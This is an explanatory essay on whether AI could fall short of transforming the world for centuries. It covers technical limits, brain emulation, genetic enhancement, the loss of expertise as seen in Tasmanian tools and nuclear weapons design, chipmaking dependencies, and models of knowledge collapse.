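# Whether AI could remain short of transforming the world for centuries

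## What a centuries-long AI plateau would be

An AI plateau is a long period in which advanced civilization continues but artificial intelligence (AI) does not change it as deeply as farming or industry did. Most debate about AI concerns how soon such a change will come. A plateau raises two other questions, which people easily confuse: whether it could last for centuries, and whether it would then be permanent or eventually end.

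Some people think technical progress accumulates until it ends any plateau. Others think a society that stopped building advanced AI could lose the skill to start again. Some think laws and entrenched interests could hold AI back indefinitely, and others that a civilization stuck at one level would eventually collapse. All of these views depend on what counts as transforming the world.

### Transformative AI

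The usual line is the one that Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, drew for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change in the world at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

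- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a change.
- They could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver.

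Karnofsky conceded that neither the rough definition nor the jobs test strictly implies the other. The jobs test measures what AI can do. A country could have machines that pass it but ban their use, and daily life would go on much as before. A transition, meaning the end of a plateau through the arrival of transformative AI, has to change the world, so the rough definition is better for studying plateaus.

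The threshold is also higher than many readers assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than during the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. By these measures, AI could matter as much as a world war without ending the plateau.

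Nobody has fixed exactly how much change counts as transformative. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four existing definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky left open whether a dramatic leap in surveillance would qualify.

During a plateau, AI may be useful, cheap and present in every office. It may even outperform all humans in some fields without transforming the world. An unbeatable chess program, for example, changes little outside chess. But Karnofsky thought that AI could transform the world through a handful of fields if those fields mattered enough, and scientific research is the obvious candidate.

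### Four reasons AI might stop short

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) considered three reasons technology in general might level off: further progress might be physically impossible, it might be too difficult, or humanity might decide against it. The list needs some rearranging to apply to AI.

A technical limit includes both physical limits and the difficulty of improving AI. Known methods stop yielding better systems, or the next improvement takes more compute (the calculation used to train or run a system) than anyone can pay for. The way past such a limit is research, which may produce a new method or lower the compute that a given capability requires, called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, keeps a running record of this progress in *AI software progress*.

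Lost capability is a different kind of plateau. In this scenario, people once knew how to build the systems, or nearly did, but then the engineers died, the chip factories closed, and tacit knowledge was lost. This is skill that people learn from each other through practice and that documents do not fully capture. Before AI could advance again, people would have to relearn these skills and rebuild the industry that AI depends on.

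Under prohibition, people still know how to build world-transforming AI, but the law or some other power stops them. Bostrom calls giving up a technology one could develop "relinquishment," and he allowed that the block might be deliberate or a side effect of institutions with other purposes. The prohibition ends if it is repealed, if one country or hidden laboratory defies it, or if whoever enforces it collapses or loses power.

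The remaining reason is slow adoption, which could cause a plateau even if nothing prevented people from building capable AI. Capable systems would exist, but firms, professions and governments would use them so little that the world barely changed. The plateau would end once use had spread widely enough, without anyone having to discover, relearn or repeal anything.

Each possible reason for a plateau calls for different evidence. The history of computing is relevant to whether AI will hit a technical limit, but it is nearly useless for judging how long a treaty will hold. A plateau can also begin for one reason and continue for another. If a ban lasted three generations, there might be nobody left alive who had ever trained a large model, and repealing the ban would not be enough to end the plateau.

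### Staying, leaving and collapsing

A simple model has three states: plateau, transition and collapse. Each year, a world on the plateau can stay there, enter transition if transformative AI arrives, or enter collapse if civilization breaks down. After a collapse, survivors may rebuild and return to the plateau, but they may also fail, and extinction would be permanent.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a plateau ends, given that it has lasted until then. It has two parts, the chance of a transition and the chance of a collapse. If both are zero forever, the plateau is an absorbing state, meaning that the world never leaves it. A plateau is temporary if it will eventually end in a transition, however long that takes, unless civilization collapses first.

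An AI plateau could last for centuries without being permanent. If every plateau had a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year, about three in five would last more than 500 years, but all of them would end eventually. Evidence that a plateau could last for centuries is therefore not evidence that it could last forever, and proof that no plateau is permanent would not rule out one lasting centuries.

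### Two maps of the long-term future

Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse (civilization repeatedly falls and recovers), plateau, and posthumanity. By posthumanity he meant a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition, whether or not anyone alters human biology. Ten years later, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) proposed four classes in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. These correspond fairly well to Bostrom's families.

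| What happens | Bostrom | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization stays at roughly one level | Plateau | Status quo |
| Civilization collapses and recovers | Recurrent collapse, if the cycle repeats | Catastrophe, with recovery |
| Humanity dies out | Extinction | Catastrophe, with extinction |
| Technology radically changes human life | Posthumanity | Technological transformation |
| Civilization expands into space | No separate family | Astronomical |

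The match is weakest in the row on technology. Bostrom's threshold for posthumanity is higher than Karnofsky's for transformative AI. Humanity went through the agricultural and industrial revolutions without becoming posthuman, so AI could cause another change of that size and still leave humanity on Bostrom's plateau. Humanity might also become posthuman through biotechnology, with AI playing only a minor part. Bostrom considered permanent plateaus unlikely, but for these reasons his view applies to AI only with some adjustment.

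He did grant plateaus "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse. A plateau is compatible with complete stasis, for instance under a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers. An endless cycle needs an odder mechanism, one that makes civilization collapse repeatedly without ever destroying it or letting it escape the cycle.

Baum and colleagues acknowledged that "status quo" is a fuzzy term. It could mean that the state of civilization stays the same, that its trends stay the same, or that its trends keep changing as they have been. World population illustrates the difference because it is still growing, but ever more slowly. They also noted that present trends in technology and the economy, compounded over centuries, would probably produce a civilization very different from today's, and that whether this counts as the status quo is a matter of interpretation.

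Even slow growth compounds, which is a problem for the idea of a long plateau. World output per person rose by about 860 percent over the twentieth century, according to figures Bostrom cites. At half a percent a year, a rate that would feel like stagnation to most people now living, the same rise takes about 450 years. If AI drove most of that growth, it would have multiplied human wealth about as much as the whole twentieth century did, and no generation would have noticed a transition.

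Karnofsky's definition doesn't require the change to be fast, so accumulated change ought to count. A plateau of several centuries therefore has to be nearly flat, at least in what AI contributes. The effects of even slow adoption add up, so adoption would have to more or less stop for a plateau to last 500 years.

Baum and colleagues judged the status quo unlikely to persist into the distant future. They looked billions of years ahead, and one of their reasons, that the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, has no bearing on the next few centuries. But they also argued that technology is changing rapidly now and that farming and industry have changed the course of civilization before, and both of these reasons are relevant to that shorter period.

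### The position in December 2026

AI progress shows no visible stall. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and helped to solve long-open problems. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without that feature gained 6 a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous high and above the trend, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Progress may be speeding up further inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with unusual access to the company, examined its pace in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration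 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the estimate.

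AI is still well short of Karnofsky's jobs test. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents attempted real freelance projects, from architecture to video, and human judges compared the results with a paid professional's. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent at the benchmark's launch. Fable 5 dates from June, and newer models may do better, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's office and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable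 Tasks* (2026). The jobs test covers most of the world's work, much of which is physical, and none of these trials included physical tasks.

If AI progress, or its effect on the world, levelled off now, people would still have machines that solve research problems in mathematics and complete a sixth of a varied set of freelance projects to a professional standard. In 2009, Bostrom dismissed stasis at the level of that time as implausible, and AI has since advanced far beyond that level. A technical limit, a ban or a loss of skill would have to take hold while AI was improving quickly, and then keep it from transforming the world for hundreds of years.

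## The case that continued progress ends any plateau

Each generation of researchers builds on the methods of the last, so a problem that one generation can't solve may be easy for the next. If technology in general works this way, any AI plateau will end as long as research continues, because someone will eventually overcome whatever stopped AI from transforming the world.

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

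Bostrom gave this view its best-known form, the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease," then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology." A technology is possible here if it is consistent with physical law and material constraints. The condition is easy to meet because it requires only that science and technology as a whole continue, not that anyone work on AI in particular.

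The conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability such as transformative AI might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. A permanent ban on AI would have that effect, but whether a ban could last depends mainly on institutions.

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not guarantee a transition, because, as Bostrom noted, obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. The conjecture is therefore a reason to expect that technical limits will be overcome, but not that slow adoption will end.

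### What a permanent technical limit would require

Bostrom defended the idea by elimination, going through what could hold technology at one level forever. He was writing about posthumanity, which is harder to reach than transformative AI, but most of his reasoning applies to both.

He began with physics and found no fundamental law that forbids the technologies in question. For AI, the human brain is more direct evidence. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, contains some 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts, which would be a few tens of dollars of household electricity a year. Ordinary matter can therefore do everything human scientists do, in a small space and with very little energy. Physics could keep machines below that level only if living tissue did something that no machine could reproduce, and no known law implies that it does.

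However, the brain's existence does not prove that engineers can find a comparable design, or that a silicon version would be anywhere near as cheap to run. Evolution took billions of years to produce the brain, and that figure may understate the difficulty, because intelligent observers exist only on planets where evolution succeeded. The brain is also no evidence that much greater intelligence is possible, but this matters less because machines that matched human scientists at a similar cost would probably be enough for a transition.

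Bostrom then considered difficulty as an obstacle. If progress requires a great many hard steps but each is feasible, people will complete them given enough time, so the number of steps can explain a delay but not a permanent failure.

A limit could be permanent only if it came from a difficulty that people cannot break into steps. Bostrom's example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, so nobody can build it by trial and error or from separately tested parts. In similar arguments, Charles Perrow had claimed that safety mechanisms can backfire by making a system more complicated, and Jaron Lanier had claimed that software had run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom thought all such arguments had problems. He added that a barrier would have to block every technology that could do the job, not just one.

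AI seems unlikely to face such a barrier. Developers train models through a huge number of small corrections, and if a model disappoints, they can train another. Evolution also built brains through small changes to animals that could already survive.

There are fewer ways for an AI plateau to end, though, because biotechnology or nanotechnology could end Bostrom's plateau without ending one in AI. If today's machine learning stalled, people could still look for another kind of AI, copy the brain into a computer, or try to produce better researchers.

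### Other kinds of AI

A new kind of AI needs an idea that nobody has had or made work yet, and enough computing power to test it. Nobody has a good way to estimate how far off an undiscovered idea is, but some researchers are looking in an obvious place, the brain.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) is a roadmap for using neuroscience to find better learning methods and design more efficient chips. It projects that a coarse model of the mouse brain, running on chips that imitate neurons, is within reach in five years, and a model based on a primate's brain in about ten. Most work so far has modelled the brains of insects and worms. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for example, researchers built the fly's wiring into a program that controls a simulated fly's body. These models are useful for testing ideas but are far from rivalling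 a language model.

### Whole brain emulation

Researchers could emulate a brain without a theory of intelligence by scanning its structure, working out how each part behaves and running the result on a computer. Bostrom wrote that a modest understanding of the brain might do if the scan were very detailed and there were enough computing power, but a poorer scan would demand more insight. Once an emulation existed, people could copy it in minutes or hours like any other software, rapidly expanding the supply of skilled labour.

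*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that brain emulation also has different bottlenecks from deep learning, so a stall in one need not hold up the other. The fullest account of the field's progress is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work into mapping how neurons connect, recording what neurons do, and modelling the result.

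Brain mapping is going well. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for the worm *C. elegans* and for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. In mammals, researchers have mapped only small samples. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain.

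Recording neural activity is much harder. Nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, and the best recording of the worm, which has only about 300 neurons, captured around half of them. In mice, scattered light hides individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues call complete single-neuron recordings of a human brain "permanently out of reach."

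That sounds like the kind of barrier Bostrom doubted, but it blocks only one method. Researchers might instead infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecular make-up, which they can measure in dead tissue with no time limit. Nobody can make this inference reliably yet, even for a small brain, and human emulation probably depends on it.

Computing power is a smaller problem. A team at Fudan University has simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at roughly 1/120th the speed of a real brain. The team largely guessed the wiring, extrapolating from an MRI scan too coarse to show single cells. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple human-scale model would need about 20,000 modern GPUs. At a kilowatt each, they would draw 20 megawatts, a million times as much power as a brain uses.

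Schons, who led the emulation report, suggests that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but that it could also take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute, a research centre where one of the report's co-authors works, describes human emulation as a matter of "when, not if." These views come from inside the field and assume that someone will pay. Still, even a date around 2100 would be early in a plateau lasting centuries.

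### Better researchers

Cleverer scientists might find a method for building transformative AI that their predecessors missed. The site If Anyone Builds It calls for a ban on frontier AI, but its *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* includes genetically enhanced humans among the reasons no such ban could last indefinitely.

Parents can already pay for a weak version. Companies such as Orchid and Herasight rank IVF embryos by predicted traits, including intelligence, Live Science (2026) reported. They use polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants. People three standard deviations above average on one such score for general cognitive ability had adult cognitive and educational outcomes about one to two standard deviations above average, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*.

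But a couple using IVF has few embryos to choose from. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that shifting a trait by one standard deviation would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple. Lab-grown eggs could supply many more embryos, which is why Herasight considers them a priority, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

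Editing embryos could have much larger effects than choosing among them. Visscher and colleagues think that in about 30 years it may be possible to edit tens or hundreds of genetic variants at once. They modelled diseases, not intelligence, and stress that researchers still know very few of the variants that cause common diseases. Many variants also affect several traits, so an edit that improves one trait may harm another.

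The technique isn't safe yet. In September 2026 a Columbia University team published experiments with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, in human embryos. Some edits reached every cell of the embryo. But the editor also sometimes deleted large pieces of chromosome and made other unpredictable changes, and the team's leader, Dieter Egli, said that safe clinical use is not currently possible, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). The startup Preventive has raised $30 million for embryo editing (Fortune, 2025), but two others closed within about a year of launching, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

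Children take decades to become scientists, so even a procedure that worked today would not affect AI research until about 2050. That is too slow to matter to most AI forecasts, but a 200-year plateau would leave time for seven or eight generations.

### Why neglected technologies get easier

Bostrom argued that general advances in instruments and understanding can eventually make even a neglected technology easy enough to develop with a tiny effort.

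Brain emulation, for example, is a small field that has received much of its help from technology developed for other purposes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Yet the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The GPUs that now run brain models were developed for video games and AI. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons running on a single general-purpose reprogrammable chip. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in diapers, so that ordinary light microscopes can show details that once required an electron microscope.

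Machine learning has helped too. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a complete mouse connectome. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts such proofreading about 80-fold, and Schons now sees a way to map the whole mouse brain for about $100 million. So even if AI stalls, the tools it has already produced could make another route cheaper.

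Schons calculates that the price per neuron would have to fall to one cent for a human connectome to cost around a billion dollars. That is 10,000 times less than the recent figure for small animals. If costs kept falling at their average rate since 1986, reaching that price would take about another 70 years. It would probably take longer, because human neurons are larger and harder to trace than fish neurons.

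This mechanism depends on progress in other fields. If chips, microscopes and biology stagnated along with AI, the existing tools would still work but would not improve. The argument is therefore stronger for a plateau confined to AI than for a general stagnation.

### How long "eventually" could be

Bostrom asked people who think a difficult technology will never arrive, "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?" This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a plateau would be permanent, but whether a plateau could last for centuries depends on which of those numbers is right.

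Brain scanning shows that a possible project can still be very far off. With $100 million of microscopes, one imaging method would take 3.75 years to cover a mouse brain and about 9,000 years to cover a human one, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Spending a hundred times as much on microscopes would cut the human figure to 90 years. The technical problem is the same in both cases and only the budget differs, so neither figure is a reason to think a human scan would never happen.

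Shared bottlenecks are a more serious worry, because the elimination argument relies on several routes. Suppose there are three, each with a 70 percent chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is about 34 percent if they fail for unrelated reasons, but 70 percent if they would all fail for the same reason.

Some of these routes share bottlenecks. New kinds of AI and brain emulation both need large numbers of advanced chips, and both would benefit from knowing how a brain's structure produces its behaviour. Genetic enhancement depends much less on chips but, like the others, it needs a wealthy society with working laboratories. Governments could also block several routes at once. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, already urges policymakers to consider prohibiting the practice. Still, a shared bottleneck rules out a transition only if the bottleneck is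 permanent. A chip shortage that lasts a century would delay everything that needs chips by about a century.

Progress may also slow down. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad also argues that one component that is hard to improve can hold back a whole system. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, the whole can never run more than ten times faster.

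Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, which could be enough for a transition. His objections therefore count mainly against a fast transition.

Falling research productivity could still add centuries to the time AI takes to transform the world. Thorstad cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept it going from 1971 to 2014, even though their research productivity fell 18-fold, by using far more money and labour. If they had held their effort at the 1971 level, and productivity had fallen evenly with each doubling, the same progress would have taken about 250 years instead of 43.

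Steeper diminishing returns would have much larger effects. If the first step towards transformative AI takes a year and each later step takes twice as much work as the one before, then with constant effort ten steps take about a thousand years and twenty take about a million. If effort grows by 2 percent a year, twenty steps take only about 500 years, but by then the world would be spending some 20,000 times as much on research as at the start. A society with a stagnant economy could not increase its spending that much, so its plateau would eventually end, but only after a wait of about a million years, which is permanent for any practical purpose.

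Diminishing returns would prevent a transition altogether only if progress had a ceiling below transformative AI. The human brain is good evidence against a physical ceiling that low. A particular method can still have such a ceiling, so it matters that there are several routes to transformative AI.

A plateau could also last forever without a ceiling. It is sure to end if its chance of ending each century stays constant, but not if that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough, as Bostrom observed of recurrent collapse. If the chance of a transition were 10 percent in the first century and halved every century after that, the chance of one ever happening would be only about 19 percent.

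A shrinking research community could produce such a steady decline, though technical difficulty alone probably would not while other fields kept supplying better tools. If each generation trained fewer people to do the work, the chance of a breakthrough could fall faster than the remaining researchers made progress. If research as a whole dwindled this way, effort would effectively have ceased, and Bostrom's conjecture would give no reason to expect the plateau to end.

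## The case that lost expertise makes a plateau permanent

People can keep using a technology long after they lose the ability to develop it. In 1995 the United States began a programme to maintain its nuclear weapons indefinitely without testing them. According to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible, said ten years later that everyone still at the weapons laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit on one bus. He added that most of them could retire the next day.

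AI expertise could be lost in the same way if developers stopped training new models. People could keep running the old ones while the engineers retired and suppliers of specialised equipment closed for lack of orders. A later generation that wanted to build better models might not know how to match even the old ones.

That would certainly prolong a plateau. To make it permanent, something would also have to stop people from ever learning the skills again.

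### How skill fades

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) models how a group can slowly lose a skill that everyone in it wants to keep. In the model, N people learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, by trying to copy the best net-maker. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The typical copy falls short by α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn, and the spread of the attempts is β.

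Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side. Two facts about this curve give the result. Its average lies εβ above its peak, where ε is about 0.577, so the average copy falls short of the teacher by α − εβ. And the best of N people is, on average, β ln N above the group's average. Each generation therefore gains β ln N by copying its best member and loses α − εβ through imperfect copying. The change in average skill is

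Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

A group needs about 620 learners to maintain a skill with an α/β of 7, and about 4,550 to maintain a harder skill with an α/β of 9. A community of 1,000 would therefore keep improving at the easier skill while steadily losing the harder one.

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost skills. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these grew rarer from about 8,000 years ago and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. They probably also lost cold-weather clothing, and perhaps fishing, though some archaeologists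 doubt that they ever fished. Their stone tools, which were simpler to make, improved a little. Henrich estimated that the island had 800 to 1,000 learners for any skill, which by his formula is enough to sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.5.

The losses lasted for thousands of years, which Henrich attributes to the small number of learners. Individual Tasmanians may have reinvented a lost tool many times, but the next generation's copies would have been worse, and the skill would have faded again before it left any trace for archaeologists.

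In the model, however, a loss lasts only as long as the group stays small. The formula depends on the current number of learners, not on how much their ancestors forgot, so skill starts to grow again once that number passes N*. Henrich also mentions a real recovery in the Banks Islands, in the Pacific. People there lost the ability to build canoes, but by the mid-nineteenth century those on the largest island were gradually relearning it, though their new canoes were cruder than the old ones.

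Two laboratory studies support the link between population size and skill. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then look at what others in their group had made. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and to improve on them. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) let learners watch either one teacher or five, then had those learners teach the next round. Over ten rounds of an image-editing task, people with five teachers got steadily better and people with one did not. A second experiment began with trained experts in tying knots, and the skill faded faster among learners with one teacher. These were short tasks in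 small groups, so they show that the mechanism can work but don't establish that it operated over millennia in Tasmania.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute the link between population size and lost skills in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Henrich's result requires people to copy the best practitioner. If they learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, skill no longer depends on population size. Learners can also make up for worse teachers by practising more. In Tasmania, bone points are the only artifact that people are known to have stopped making, and they were easier to make than the baskets and bark canoes that Tasmanians went on making. Vaesen and colleagues also list eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations for complex technology, and six found no effect of population.

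The evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard, one of the critics, had found with Ruttle and other colleagues in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Vaesen and colleagues reply that such results may reflect specialisation, since larger societies can support people who practise one craft full-time.

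Tasmania is thus weak evidence for a theory of permanent loss. But the objection about copying applies less to modern engineering, where students and employers do look for the best teachers and methods. Henrich's formula also depends on the number of people learning a particular speciality, and even in a world of eight billion people, a speciality can have only a few dozen practitioners. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* describes a model of specialised guilds in which dividing up the work may let a society maintain more kinds of technology but also make it more likely to lose some of them.

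### Whether anyone could uninvent the bomb

Nuclear weapons design is one of these specialities. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argued that humanity could "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because part of the skill exists only in the people who practise it. If designers died without training successors, textbooks would still explain nuclear physics, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

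Their evidence, set out at length in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins with how badly the first designers of the atomic bomb misjudged the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was engineering, such as casting explosives into precise shapes without cracks or bubbles.

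By the late 1980s, nuclear weapon designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. They relied on experience to decide which parts of a simulation to trust and whether a scratch on a component mattered. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The United States had only about 50 good designers. One had tried to put the group's knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up.

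These designers had a motive to stress their own judgment, since many were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. But colleagues who supported a ban didn't deny that judgment mattered, and the record of other countries' programmes also suggests that it did.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb |
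| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known help with design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Scraps of Soviet data on implosion |

The Soviet and British teams both tried to copy the American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British had compiled a manual from memory to avoid repeating the work of Los Alamos, but they still repeated much of it, partly because nobody in the group knew, for example, how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master implosion.

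The same record is also the best reason to doubt that such losses are permanent. All the programmes in the table succeeded within about a decade, even though they also had to spend an unknown share of that time producing their own plutonium or enriched uranium. The first tests all seem to have worked, except those of Livermore, a second American laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. So if the bomb were "uninvented", a country would start about where the original inventors were in 1942, three years before they succeeded, but with better textbooks and computers.

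*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. Governments would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions and change what the weapons mean to people. Skill can also survive after its main form of practice stops. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that American laboratories trained a new generation of weapons scientists without nuclear tests, using supercomputers and limited underground experiments. The weapons' reliability still depends on expert judgment, which survived because someone was willing to pay to maintain it.

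### Chipmaking

AI depends on a physical industry at least as intricate as bomb-making. Manufacturers make the most advanced chips by printing patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV printing machines, and it depends on two German companies, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers. If one of the three closed and its staff scattered, the other two could not make the machines by themselves.

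ASML had experienced staff, working suppliers and eager customers, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only at the end of the 2010s, more than a decade after ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006. If the history of the bomb is any guide, a new team with complete drawings would need about as long, and longer if it also had to rebuild the firms that supply the mirrors and lasers. Buying finished machines would not remove the problem. Iraq bought much of the equipment for its nuclear programme abroad and, as MacKenzie and Spinardi note, still needed time to learn to operate it.

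But the loss of EUV alone would not end AI development. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI in the early 2020s, without it. Chipmakers who lost EUV could go back to processes of that period, though developers would need more chips and electricity for the same compute. Large-scale training would stop altogether only if the world also lost these older processes, which more companies in more countries know how to run.

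Chip manufacturers also supply phones, cars and ordinary computers, so an AI plateau would not by itself put them out of business. They might stop improving, or abandon the special designs that AI uses, but they would still have engineers who knew how to make a modern processor. The whole industry would disappear only if the economy around it declined so far that it looked more like a collapse than a plateau.

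### When useful AI discourages learning

Expertise could also fade because AI is useful. If people can get good advice without studying, they may stop producing the knowledge needed for the next advance. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which this process can destroy a society's general knowledge completely.

A doctor, for instance, needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about the patient. The basic model makes four assumptions about the two:

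- Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. A list of symptoms doesn't help a doctor who knows nothing about diseases.
- Studying a case produces both kinds, but the doctor's own reward comes from the specific kind. The general lessons mostly benefit others.
- AI gives advice about the specific case and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people must keep renewing it.

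As the AI's advice improves, people study less and so add less to general knowledge. With less general knowledge, studying a particular case becomes less worthwhile, so people study even less. This can continue until nobody studies and no general knowledge is left. The AI still gives accurate advice about each case, but nobody knows enough to use it.

Whether a society can get stuck there depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for studying. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², and the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X. If a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by E percent, the effort people make is proportional to X^(E/2). When E is less than 4, this effort shrinks more slowly than the maintenance requirement as X falls, so even a tiny stock of knowledge grows back. When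 E is more than 4, effort shrinks faster than the requirement, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

When E exceeds 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate AI is. If its accuracy is above a certain level, knowledge disappears however much a society starts with. Below that level, a society can sustain its knowledge if it starts above a threshold, and otherwise loses all of it.

Unlike Henrich's model, this threshold makes a permanent loss possible. If knowledge fell far enough, people would go on losing it even after they switched off the AI, because too little would be left to make studying worthwhile.

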